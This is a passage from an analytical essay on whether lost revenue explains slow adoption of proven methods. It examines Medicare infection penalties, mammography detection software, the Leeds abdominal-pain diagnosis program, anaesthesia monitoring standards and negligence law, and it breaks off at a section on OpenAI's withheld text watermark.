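The main opposing evidence Gai reviews is a 2024 study by Wood and colleagues, which found significant reductions across 2,896 hospitals from 2013 to 2020. The study had little data from before the programme, so it is hard to know whether the improvement had already begun.

### Why the penalties may have done so little

The design of the programme weakens the incentive to improve. Because Medicare always penalises the worst quarter of hospitals, one that improves can still lose money if the others improve as much. A hospital safely in the middle gains nothing by getting better. Medicare's separate penalty for readmissions works on a sliding scale of up to 3%. HFMA, an association of hospital finance managers, expects it to reach 83% of eligible hospitals in the 2027 fiscal year, at an average of 0.48% (*FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary*, 2026). Sankaran and colleagues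 recommended a similar scale for infections.

Hospitals also have reason to doubt that the score reflects their work. Vsevolozhskaya and colleagues (2021), whose study Gai reviews, found that changes in how Medicare calculated the score affected the penalties more than changes in the hospitals' performance did. *Teaching and Safety-Net Hospital Penalization in the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* (Serpa, Gemeinhardt and colleagues, 2024) found that major teaching hospitals serving many poor patients were twice as likely to be penalized as hospitals with neither characteristic. Some of these hospitals may give worse care, but they also treat sicker patients. A manager who thinks the penalty results from treating sicker patients has little reason to spend money on avoiding it.

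Hospitals can also improve their scores without preventing infections. Four of the six measures depend on laboratory tests, so a hospital that tests fewer patients will find fewer infections. *A business case for diagnostic stewardship* reports that stricter rules about when to test have cut recorded *C. difficile* gut infections by 75% and recorded urinary catheter infections by 30%. Restricting tests is often good medicine, because a test can pick up harmless bacteria and lead to needless antibiotics. The guide also recommends it as a way to avoid the penalty. Such changes could make the programme look more successful than it is, which makes the mostly negative findings harder to dismiss.

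Medicare's rules also didn't reduce the largest gain from complications, which came from privately insured patients. In Eappen's hospitals, a complication in a Medicare patient added less than a twentieth as much to contribution margin as one in a privately insured patient. A penalty of $200,000 to $600,000 equals the extra margin from five to fifteen privately insured patients with complications. A hospital with empty beds that cared only about money might accept the penalty. So the failure of Medicare's rules doesn't prove that income is irrelevant. A fairer test would require private insurers to stop paying extra for complications too.

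The revenue explanation fits Michigan less well, because hospitals there acted while every insurer was still paying extra for complications. The explanation may still hold if it is limited to cases where the people who decide know they will lose money and the loss is large enough to matter to them, as it was for California's court reporters. In Michigan the possible loss was small and hard to notice, and the doctors and nurses could see patients dying of infections they knew how to prevent.

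Publicity also puts pressure on hospitals, regardless of who pays the bill. Since 2004, some states have made hospitals publish infection rates after certain operations, and Medicare now publishes infection figures for individual hospitals on its website. Hospitals that fail to report their quality data lose a quarter of their annual payment increase, according to a July 2026 fact sheet from CMS. Publication, penalties and the spread of the checklist overlapped, so it is difficult to attribute the general fall in infections to any one of them.

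Medicare made no changes to the penalty programme in its rules for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, and it expects 721 of 2,891 hospitals to lose the 1%.

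## Two checks on the revenue explanation: mammography software and a diagnosis program for abdominal pain

Medicare's decision to pay extra for software that looks for cancer on mammograms (X-rays of the breast) may have changed medical practice much more than its refusal to pay extra for infections, which seems to have changed little in hospitals. In 2001 American radiologists used the software on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. By 2008 they used it on 74% of those in the Medicare population, although the evidence that it helped radiologists was weak and contradictory.

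By contrast, a British program for diagnosing abdominal pain did very well in its early trials and did not reduce any doctor's income, but the National Health Service (NHS) never used it routinely.

These cases test two predictions of the revenue explanation. If income largely decides which methods doctors use, a method that earns them money should spread even without good proof that it works. If lost income is the main obstacle to proven methods, a proven method that doesn't reduce anyone's income should spread easily.

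### Software that marks mammograms

Computer-aided detection scans a mammogram for patterns that can indicate cancer, such as specks of calcium, and marks each suspicious area. The radiologist then decides whether any marked area needs more tests. The FDA approved the first such program in 1998, after promising tests on selected sets of mammograms. Those tests could show that the software marked cancers, but not that a busy radiologist would pick out the right marks.

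That is difficult because almost all the marks are false alarms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) considers the most optimistic estimate, that the software raises sensitivity by 20%. A radiologist who would otherwise find four or five cancers in 1,000 women would then find one more, but would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to do so.

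Congress required Medicare to cover the software, and Medicare increased its payment in 2002. In 2003 it paid $19.13 per mammogram on top of the ordinary fee, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003). Of this, $3.31 was for the radiologist's work and $15.82 for the equipment and staff. A centre that used the software on 5,000 Medicare patients a year would have received about $96,000, whether or not the software helped it find more cancers. Clinics had received no such payment for using Sedasys.

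The timing suggests that the fee helped the software spread, but centres were also replacing film with digital machines, which made the software easier to use. Some radiologists may also have wanted it because they feared being sued over a missed cancer. In one early study of 43 centres, three of the 24 for-profit centres adopted the software, compared with four of the 19 others. The numbers are small and nonprofit centres need income too, but there is no sign here that for-profit centres were quicker to adopt it.

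A centre that bought the software in 2008 could also point to favourable research. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports a 2008 American study in which the software helped radiologists working alone find more cancers, with only a small increase in women called back for tests. The study's author, Gromet, argued that most American practices could not afford to have a second radiologist read every mammogram, and that the software seemed to offer a comparable benefit. A randomised trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, concluded that one reader with the software could be an alternative to two readers.

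### What the software did in ordinary practice

In 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton, a family physician at the University of California, Davis, reported on 429,345 mammograms that 222,135 women had at the 43 centres, in three states, between 1998 and 2002. After seven of the centres began using the software, they did 20% more biopsies but found almost exactly as many cancers per 1,000 mammograms. One member of the team advised the software's manufacturer and owned shares in it, so the team is unlikely to have been biased against the product.

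Sensitivity, the share of cancers found, rose from 80.4% to 84.0%. But only 156 women at these centres had cancer after the software arrived, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Fenton's team estimated that a reliable answer would take about 750,000 mammograms.

Lehman and her co-authors came close to that number. They studied 625,625 digital mammograms taken of 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists had used the software on 495,818 of the mammograms.

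| | Fenton: before software | Fenton: after software | Lehman: without software | Lehman: with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| False positive rate | 9.8% | 12.8% | 8.6% | 8.4% |
| Women called back for tests | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |

Lehman's study did not find the extra false alarms that Fenton's did, and neither study found a clear gain in sensitivity. The results of a larger study by Fenton, covering 1.6 million mammograms, fall between the two. After centres adopted the software, the share of women called back rose from 8.4% to 8.9% while sensitivity stayed the same, according to NEJM Clinician.

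None of these researchers assigned the software at random, and radiologists may have used it more on difficult cases. Lehman and colleagues therefore separately analyzed 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without. These radiologists detected 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it, possibly because they were more likely to overlook cancers the software failed to mark. The researchers advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. Overall, the studies make a large benefit from the software unlikely but provide weaker evidence that it made radiologists worse.

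Radiologists did find slightly more ductal carcinoma in situ with the software, 1.2 cases per 1,000 mammograms compared with 0.9 without it. These are abnormal cells that have not spread beyond a milk duct. Some would never cause harm, but treating them still costs money. The ASCO Post describes a study of Medicare patients in which Medicare spent $163 million on fees for the software and about $115 million more on the tests and treatment that followed from its use.

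### The end of the separate fee

Most centres kept using the software despite the unfavourable studies. *Utilization of Computer-Aided Detection for Digital Screening Mammography in the United States* (2018) tested whether the studies had led centres to stop. According to Radiology Business, it found that 91.4% of centres with digital machines used the software in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016.

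By 2015 Medicare was paying about $7 per mammogram for the software, little more than a third of the 2003 rate, though many private insurers paid over $20. If the fee alone had kept the software in use, a cut of that size might have led some centres to stop using it. But once a centre owns the software, running it on another mammogram presumably costs very little, so even $7 is worth collecting.

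Fenton argued in a 2015 editorial that Medicare should stop covering the software, as Imaging Technology News (2015) reports. The separate fee ended on January 1, 2017, when new billing codes for mammograms included the software, according to a notice from the insurer EmblemHealth (2016). RACmonitor's *Radiology question for the week of January 23, 2017* (2017) reports that Medicare kept its old code numbers until 2018 because of problems with its claims system, but changed what they covered. After the change, a centre received the same amount for a mammogram whether or not it used the software.

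This change in payment alone could have been a good test of the revenue explanation, but the last survey of use dates from March 2016, before the change took effect. Even a later survey might not have settled the matter, since a centre that already had the software would have saved little by switching it off. It would be more useful to know whether new centres still bought it.

### The Leeds program

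Sudden abdominal pain is hard to diagnose because appendicitis can look like pain that will go away on its own. The appendix may perforate and spread infection if the surgeon waits too long, but a surgeon who operates too soon may remove a healthy appendix.

F. T. de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, and his colleagues built a program to help diagnose abdominal pain. A doctor recorded the patient's symptoms and examination results on a form. The program compared them with the records of earlier patients with known diagnoses and gave a probability for each of several common conditions. It used Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

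This example of the calculation uses two possible diagnoses and invented figures. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients have appendicitis and 60 have pain with no serious cause. The doctor finds that the pain has moved to the lower right of the abdomen, which happens in 70% of appendicitis cases and 20% of the others. The muscles there are also tense, which happens in 80% of appendicitis cases and 30% of the others.

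| | Appendicitis | No serious cause | Probability of appendicitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Pain has moved to the lower right | 40 × 0.7 = 28 | 60 × 0.2 = 12 | 28 ÷ 40 = 70% |
| Muscles are also tense | 28 × 0.8 = 22.4 | 12 × 0.3 = 3.6 | 22.4 ÷ 26 = 86% |

The real program did the same calculation with more symptoms and more diseases. Multiplying the percentages assumes that, among patients with the same disease, having one symptom does not make another more likely. If the two signs tend to occur together in these patients, the calculation gives the second too much weight, and 86% is too high.

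In 1971 de Dombal's team tested the program on 304 patients at the General Infirmary in Leeds and kept its answers from the doctors treating them. The program's first-choice diagnosis was right in 91.8% of cases, while the most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6%. It recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, and the senior doctors 75. The surgeons performed more than twenty needless operations, while following the program would have led to six.

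The comparison was fairly favorable to the doctors. The program worked from notes that a less senior doctor made on first seeing the patient, while the senior doctor often arrived hours later, when the signs were clearer. The researchers also counted the program's diagnoses as failures for eight patients whose conditions were not on its list. But the program's developers tested it in their own hospital, so the result did not show that it would work elsewhere.

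### The trial in eight hospitals

Adams, Chan and colleagues, including de Dombal, tested the program at eight English centres and reported the results in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (1986). This time the doctors could see the program's answers. The trial involved more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients, of whom 4,075 came to hospital before the program was introduced and 12,662 afterwards.

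| | Before the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Diagnosis correct after tests and consultation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Appendix already perforated at operation | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Operations that found nothing needing emergency surgery | 313 a year | 174 a year |
| Errors that delayed surgery by a day or endangered life | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

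The fall in deaths could be due to chance, but the other improvements are too large for that. Cost was not much of an obstacle. A computer cost £2,500, plus £500 a year for upkeep, and some centres also paid a part-time assistant about £3,000 a year. Adams and his co-authors estimated direct savings of £210,000 over two years, or about £13,000 a year for each centre.

The trial had no randomly chosen control group, and doctors may take more care when they know that someone is checking their diagnoses. The researchers reduced this problem in four of the hospitals by giving different groups of doctors different kinds of help. Doctors who had only the paper form, which reminded them what to ask and look for, improved from 45.7% to 56.7%. Those who also had the computer reached 64.8%. More than half of the gain therefore came with the form.

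### Why it stayed little used

Doctors in NHS hospitals earned salaries, so a surgeon who avoided a needless operation lost no fee. The program also left the diagnosis to the doctor and threatened nobody's job. Lost income therefore cannot plausibly explain why the program failed to spread.

Time is a better explanation. When Adams and colleagues surveyed users after the trial, 30% of the 76 who replied said that the program took too long when they were busy. Doctors completed the form for 77% of patients. When they were supposed to consult the computer, they used it themselves in 44% of cases, and a research assistant did it for them in another 30%. Without the assistant, use would probably have been lower. Computers in the early 1980s were also slow, and every symptom had to be entered by hand.

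Doctors could also get much of the benefit without the program. In a later study of 12,506 patients at one hospital in London and one in Yorkshire, the form, the program and a teaching package each improved diagnosis when used alone. A hospital could reasonably keep the form and train its junior doctors without using the program.

But the gains did not last. In a longer trial of 552 patients in Leeds, the share of appendices that perforated before the operation fell from 36% to 4%. After the trial closed in August 1972, the share drifted back towards the old level. Junior doctors change jobs often, so a hospital that wanted to keep the improvement would have had to train each new group and make sure they kept filling in the forms.

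The most serious doubt was whether the program worked in other hospitals. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested a program of this kind on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. It was right in 48% to 59% of them, an amended version in 56% to 62%, and the doctors in 65%. He concluded that such programs had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. Even in the English trial, the program's own first choice was right in only 68% of the cases where doctors used it, compared with 92% in the original test. The program could not take account of signs, such as tenderness, that a doctor failed to notice, and Adams and his co-authors attributed the lower accuracy to the inexperience of the doctors who supplied the information.

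Sutton's result contradicts the English trial less directly than it may seem to, because he compared the program with doctors, whereas the English researchers compared doctors before and after they received help. A program that is less accurate than a doctor can still improve the doctor's work by prompting a second look or a more thorough examination. But an NHS manager who read both papers in 1989 would have had an honest reason to hesitate. The evidence had looked stronger before then, yet the program had not come into routine use.

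Doctors' trust in their own judgement may have played a part as well. The psychologist Paul Meehl had argued since 1954 that simple statistical rules usually predict at least as well as experts who weigh the same facts in their heads. In 1996 he and William Grove reviewed 136 comparisons from medicine, psychology and other fields. The statistical method was clearly more accurate in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the experts were better in eight.

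Experts often object that a formula will miss the exceptional case. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given night. He agreed that anyone who knows the professor has just broken his leg should overrule the formula, but he thought experts see such exceptions far too often and so make more mistakes by overruling it than they prevent.

Grove and Meehl listed threats to professionals' self-image and a belief that formulas dehumanise the people they describe, as well as fear of losing their jobs, among the reasons professionals went on ignoring these results. Those first two motives would affect salaried doctors as much as anyone, but the English trial offers little direct evidence of them. Only 5% of the doctors who answered the survey disapproved of the program on principle, and 94% wanted it to be more widely available. Doctors who disliked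 the program may have been less likely to reply, but its users seem to have objected more to the extra work than to the idea.

Junior doctors in Leeds also earned nothing extra for that work, which took ten minutes at a keyboard, whereas a mammography centre collected a fee each time it used its software. Much of the hospital's saving was in empty beds, which the researchers admitted might go unused. Payment helped to spread mammography software that had little evidence behind it, while the Leeds program stayed marginal even when its evidence looked good and nobody stood to lose by it. A proven method may therefore go unused because nobody gains enough from it to put up with the trouble of using it, even if nobody is protecting a fee.

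### AI for breast screening in 2026

Newer AI for mammograms learns from large collections of images and has much better evidence behind it than the older software. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or the usual method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*).

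Screening with the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Finding more cancers is not always good, since some may be harmless. The trial therefore mainly measured the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal result and before the next screening is due.

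The final results came out in January 2026. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced this as "fewer missed cancer cases", but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The researchers aimed to show only that the AI was not more than 20% worse, and they narrowly succeeded, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The evidence on sensitivity is stronger, with 80.5% for the AI group and 73.8% for the group without it, and the false positive rate was 1.5% in both.

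Public screening programmes have a clear reason to want AI that reads mammograms. European guidelines recommend two readers, and several countries lack the radiologists to provide them, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. A programme that already pays for both readings keeps the saving when AI makes one of them unnecessary. Few radiologists need to worry about their income, because they are in short supply.

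An American practice would gain much less, because one radiologist usually reads each mammogram there. For 1,000 mammograms, it needs 1,000 readings. The Swedish programme needed about 2,000 before the AI and, after a 44% cut, about 1,120 with it, still more than the American practice needs now. The Swedish accuracy figures may not carry over either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the trial's interim analysis, in which Swedish radiologists called back about 2% of women, compared with about 9% for the American radiologists in Lehman's study.

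The American payment system gives practices little encouragement to add computer-aided detection software. Medicare's 2026 price for a diagnostic mammogram of both breasts is $157.77, including $46.66 for the radiologist, according to Hologic's *2026 coding & reimbursement guide* (2026). The price still covers computer-aided detection "when performed", so a practice that adds the software gets nothing extra. Given these incentives, public programmes should adopt it faster than American practices, but there are no comparable figures for 2026 to confirm this.

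An American radiologist who is paid per mammogram could profit from AI that speeds up reading, because reading more mammograms in a day would bring in more fees. AI would threaten the radiologist's income only if it read some mammograms without a radiologist. The MASAI trial did not test that, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

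## Patient monitoring in anaesthesia: standards, insurers and negligence law

In the 1980s American anaesthetists made continuous monitoring of patients' oxygen and breathing routine within a few years, before anyone had tested it in a large randomised trial. Monitoring did not reduce their fees, and it was likely to lower their malpractice premiums, which in Massachusetts were five times those of the lowest-risk doctors. This quick adoption is consistent with the idea that income influences which methods professionals use.

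### What the monitors detect

During general anaesthesia, a machine often breathes for the patient through a tube in the windpipe. If the anaesthetist mistakenly puts the tube in the gullet, or a hose comes loose, no oxygen reaches the lungs and the patient can suffer brain damage within minutes. Anaesthetists used to rely on signs such as the colour of the patient's skin, which can change late.

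A pulse oximeter shines light through the skin, usually at a fingertip, to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. A reading below 90% counts as hypoxaemia, or low blood oxygen. A capnograph measures the carbon dioxide in the patient's breath. Stomach gas normally contains hardly any carbon dioxide, so a capnograph can show within a few breaths that a breathing tube has gone into the oesophagus instead of the windpipe, often before the oximeter reading starts to fall.

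### What the accidents cost

In the 1970s, anaesthesia accounted for about 3.5% of American malpractice claims but 11% of their cost, according to Pierce's *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining* (1989). In the early 1980s, anaesthetists made up 3% of the medical faculty at Harvard's teaching hospitals but accounted for over 12% of insurance payouts, as Eichhorn recalls in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (2020). A 1982 television documentary about anaesthetic disasters added to the pressure on the specialty.

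In the mid-1970s, some insurers stopped selling malpractice cover and others raised premiums as much as fivefold. Doctors in California responded by founding their own insurer, The Doctors' Company. Its president described the results in *CA Insurer Notes Fewer Claims, Lower Premiums* (Sabella, 1987). From 1975, the company's policies required anaesthetists to use two methods of monitoring at once and forbade them to leave the room unless someone equally competent took over. The insurer thus imposed part of the later national standards about ten years before the profession did.

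### The Harvard and national standards

Harvard's hospitals insured themselves, and their insurer asked whether accidents were preventable. In response, a committee led by the anaesthetist John Eichhorn wrote rules for monitoring. The anaesthesia department adopted them in March 1985 and revised them that July. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) describes the rules as mandatory at all nine hospitals and reports that resistance was "anticipated but not seen".

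Ellison Pierce, president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) in 1984, had set up a national committee on standards, and Eichhorn brought it the Harvard rules as a model. The society adopted its own version in October 1986. The first standard required qualified anaesthesia staff to stay in the room throughout. Until then, some anaesthetists had left patients on a ventilator while they took a break. The second required continual checks of oxygen, breathing, circulation and temperature. Staff had to measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes and use an alarm that sounded if the ventilator became disconnected.

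At first the society only "encouraged" pulse oximetry and capnography. *ASA Adopts Basic Monitoring Standards* (Eichhorn, 1987) reports that the committee thought it impractical to require very expensive equipment that might be in short supply. Pierce predicted that by the end of 1988 manufacturers would have sold enough oximeters for every operating room in the country. The society made oximetry compulsory in 1989 and capnography later. If Pierce was right, most hospitals already had oximeters by then, and the rule mainly affected those that didn't.

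Eichhorn writes that most American anaesthetists already followed some version of the other standards too, which helps to explain why the resolution passed easily. The standards didn't threaten anyone's fees, and the first one protected anaesthetists' work by requiring one of them to be present. The society later opposed the Sedasys machine, which needed no anaesthetist in the room.

### Discounts for compliance

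In 1987 the Massachusetts insurance commissioner approved an agreement between the state's anaesthetists and a state-controlled insurer. Anaesthetists who promised to follow the ASA standards, and to use oximetry and capnography where appropriate, would get 15% or 20% off their premiums, depending on the type of policy. The insurer also moved them to lower risk classes as their claims fell. Turpin (1990) reports in *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* that the full premium fell from $24,268 a year to $17,219 by July 1990, and that the discount brought it down to about $13,775, a total reduction of 43%.

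Insurers elsewhere made similar offers. In Texas the discount for following the standards rose from 6% in 1987 to 25% by 1990. A Louisiana insurer required oximeters and took 20% off the premium in return.

At Harvard, premiums for anaesthetists fell by 33% between 1988 and 1989, but part of this came from a cut for every specialty (Holzer, 1989, *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses*). Eichhorn, drawing on his own experience as a member of the faculty, puts the reduction from 1986 to 1991 at 66%.

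These discounts came too late to explain why the profession wrote the standards. Harvard's insurer began lowering anaesthetists' risk class about two years after the Harvard rules took effect, and the Massachusetts agreement followed the society's vote. High premiums are a more plausible motive, since they had been a problem for a decade. The discounts may have persuaded reluctant anaesthetists to comply, but a Colorado insurer that offered voluntary guidelines without a discount also reported fewer claims.

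### Whether the standards prevented accidents

Eichhorn studied about a million healthy or mildly ill patients who had anaesthesia at the Harvard hospitals between 1976 and 1988. He found 11 major accidents due solely to anaesthesia and judged that better monitoring would have prevented eight of them. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, a review by Islam and Auerbach for the US government, reports that only one of the accidents happened after the hospitals adopted the standards in mid-1985, but that the difference in frequency was not statistically significant.

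Eleven accidents in a million patients is about one in 91,000. Pierce counts some 280,000 anaesthetics at the hospitals between August 1985 and early 1989, which would produce about three accidents at that rate. Seeing only one could easily be luck. Eichhorn was also judging the effect of rules he had helped to write.

Malpractice claims seem to show a bigger change, but the figures are unreliable. For the Massachusetts insurer, Pierce gives 27 major claims for oxygen starvation in the 18 months to the end of 1986, while Turpin gives an average of six to eight a year from 1975 to mid-1987. Both report none in 1988. According to Turpin, all six claims from the second half of 1987 involved anaesthetists who had not joined the discount programme. This is encouraging, though more careful anaesthetists may have been more likely to join.

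The Californian figures are more informative because they begin before the new monitors were common. In 1976 The Doctors' Company charged anaesthetists $15,389, which was 58% more than its average for all doctors. By 1987 it charged them $16,199, which was 17% less than the average. Oximeters had only just come into wider use, so most of this improvement must have had other causes. These may have included the insurer's own rules, better training and safer drugs. Pierce acknowledges, as do Islam and Auerbach, that people in the field disagreed about how much credit the standards deserved.

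### The Danish trial

The largest randomised test of oximetry was published four years after the American society made it compulsory. In *Randomized evaluation of pulse oximetry in 20,802 patients*, Moller, Pedersen and colleagues (1993) noted that the method was already widespread, although few data showed that it helped patients. They randomly assigned Danish surgical patients to monitoring with or without an oximeter during the operation and in the recovery room. The results below are from a later review, *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014).

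| | With oximeter | Without oximeter |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,312 | 10,490 |
| Staff detected low blood oxygen | 7.9% | 0.4% |
| One or more complications after surgery | 10% | 9.4% |
| Deaths in hospital | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Deaths possibly due to anaesthesia | 3 | 4 |

Staff found about twenty times as many cases of low oxygen with the oximeter, mainly because they missed most cases without it. They responded by giving more oxygen and more of a drug that reverses the effects of opioids. Yet the monitored patients had no fewer complications overall, so most of the episodes that staff missed in the other group probably did no lasting harm. However, fewer monitored patients showed signs of too little blood reaching the heart muscle (12, compared with 26 of the others).

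The anaesthetists had a higher opinion of the oximeter than the results supported. In a questionnaire, 18% said it had helped them avoid a serious event, and 80% felt more secure using one.

The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in complications from 9.5% to 8%, but it was far too small to show whether oximeters prevent the rare disasters that had led to the standards. At Harvard's rate of one major accident in 91,000 patients, a trial of 20,802 would probably have included none. The trial also tested only the oximeter, so it could not show whether capnography, alarms or the rule about staying in the room saved lives.

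The other main evidence comes from malpractice claims. For *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989), anaesthetists reviewed 1,175 closed claims and judged whether more monitoring would have prevented the injury. Pedersen and colleagues report that the reviewers thought it would have in nearly 60% of the cases of death and brain damage, but note that the study had no control group. The reviewers also knew how each case had ended, which makes missed warnings easier to spot.

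Islam and Auerbach conclude that the profession adopted the standards on "only speculative evidence". That may have been reasonable for a cheap and nearly harmless precaution against a catastrophe. But the evidence was much weaker than that for document-review software or courtroom recording, both of which spread more slowly. Anaesthetists had a financial reason to adopt the standards, and they also badly wanted to prevent their patients' deaths.

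### When a court can overrule custom

The anaesthetists wrote their own standards, so a court could hold them to rules their profession had accepted. When an entire trade omits a precaution, a court must instead decide whether common practice is a defence. The leading American case is *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow. The tugs' owner had not supplied radio receivers, and the crews' own sets were not working, so the captains missed a forecast of worsening weather. Four other tows had taken shelter.

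Judge Learned Hand held the tugs partly liable for the losses. A suitable receiver cost little and would have protected the barges. He wrote that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that the courts must have the final say on what care requires.

Hand's famous principle, that a court may find a universal practice negligent, went further than he needed to decide the case. Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, a page of extracts for economics students, includes his remark that there was "no custom at all" about radios. One line supplied them to its tugs, and the others left the matter to their crews.

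The Washington Supreme Court applied the principle to doctors in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had seen two ophthalmologists for years about her contact lenses. In October 1968, when she was 32, one of them measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve. By then she had lost almost all her peripheral vision. Expert witnesses for both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease.

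The court ruled that the doctors were negligent anyway. The test was simple, harmless and fairly cheap, and it could have saved her sight. The judges decided the question themselves instead of leaving it to a jury, and they quoted Hand's opinion in support.

The ruling is open to criticism because the judges did not weigh the burden of testing everyone. Among patients over 40, 2% to 3% had glaucoma, so doctors would find one case in every 33 to 50 tests. Among younger patients, they would need about 25,000 tests to find one. If 1% of healthy young patients had a misleadingly high reading, about 250 of them would need further tests for each real case found. Finding that case might still justify the testing, but a doctor who followed the usual practice was hardly careless. Justice Robert Utter agreed that Helling should win but thought the court was really imposing liability without fault.

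Lost income doesn't explain the omission in either case. A radio would not have reduced a tug owner's fees, and an ophthalmologist could presumably have charged for the extra tests. Courts do not need to find a financial motive before they overrule a custom, so they could also overrule one that a profession keeps to protect its fees.

### How far Helling reached

In most negligence cases, following custom is good but not conclusive evidence of reasonable care. Doctors have traditionally had more protection, because courts asked only whether they had done what their profession normally did. Under that rule, doctors are not negligent for omitting a useful precaution if their whole specialty omits it.

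Washington's doctors asked the legislature to reverse *Helling*, while other groups resisted. A 1975 bill would have held doctors to the skill and care "practiced" by others in their profession. According to a committee report, it was meant to restore the law before *Helling*. But legislators changed "practiced" to "possessed" before passing the bill, and the Washington Supreme Court majority relied on that change in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979). It reasoned that ophthalmologists possessed the skill to do a simple test even if they did not usually do it, so *Helling* still applied. Justice James Dolliver objected that the court was defeating the legislature's purpose.

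In 1976 the legislature passed a second law requiring the care expected of a "reasonably prudent" health care provider. In *Harris v. Groth* (1983), Justice Utter of the Washington Supreme Court wrote that legislators had considered the word "average" and chosen "reasonably prudent" instead. Professional custom was therefore only some evidence of proper care, and neither of the two statutes that came out of the doctors' campaign had restored their old protection.

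*Harris* also limited the principle's practical effect. Except in unusual cases like Helling's, a patient needs an expert witness to say that the doctor acted unreasonably. Such witnesses usually come from the profession whose custom is in question, though the court allowed qualified outsiders to testify.

Other states may now move in the same direction. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law. Restatements summarise the law, and courts often follow them but are not required to. This one defines reasonable care as what is "regarded as competent among similar medical providers", according to Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025). Danford's *New legal standard redefines medical negligence* (2025) reports that juries could sometimes find a customary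 practice inadequate under the restatement.

The new definition is more cautious than *Helling* because it still looks to what similar providers regard as competent, but it separates that from what they usually do. A jury could hear evidence that specialists knew a method was better and did not use it. Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, expect states to adopt the change at different speeds, if at all, and many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

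### Why the standards took hold

The anaesthetists who could prevent accidents also paid the insurance premiums. Where a hospital bought the new monitors, they could get the discount on their premiums without paying for the equipment. With Sedasys, by contrast, clinics would have borne the cost while insurers kept most of the savings.

Discounts for compliance gave anaesthetists a stronger incentive to follow the standards than high premiums alone would have. Insurers set prices for anaesthetists as a group, so without a discount, one who ignored the standards would still benefit if colleagues followed them and claims fell. The discount rewarded each anaesthetist individually for complying, which made it a selective incentive of the kind Olson described. Proposals to insure AI developers rely on a similar link between precautions and price.

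The standards were also short and easy to check. An insurer could ask whether an operating room had an oximeter, and after an accident a lawyer could look for gaps in the record of blood pressure readings. Several specialties asked the Massachusetts insurer for lower rates in return for safety measures, but it accepted only anaesthesiology as a suitable test. Many medical errors, such as a wrong diagnosis, are harder to prevent with a few fixed steps. Even in anaesthesia, a checklist could confirm that a monitor was running but not that anyone was paying attention to it, and Eichhorn says that attention was the real purpose.

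Anaesthetists probably accepted the rules more readily because their own society had written them. The society deliberately called them "standards" instead of guidelines, so that anyone who ignored them would be in trouble in court. Eichhorn calls a lawsuit over an injury during wilful deviation a "guaranteed automatic loser" for the anaesthetist, although the patient would normally still have to prove that the deviation caused the injury. He thinks the society is now very unlikely to write more standards this detailed, partly because the legal consequences are so great.

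## The ChatGPT text watermark that OpenAI did not release

A text watermark is a pattern in an AI model's choice of words that readers can't see but a detector can find. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, had one ready by about 2023 and held it back. Nearly 30% of ChatGPT users had told the company they would use ChatGPT less if it marked its text and a rival did not. OpenAI did not announce a text watermark until October 2026, and then for the European Union, where the law now requires one.

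The threat to revenue seems to explain OpenAI's delay, but the company also had reasons to doubt how well the watermark would work. Nobody outside OpenAI could check its tests.

### How a text watermark works

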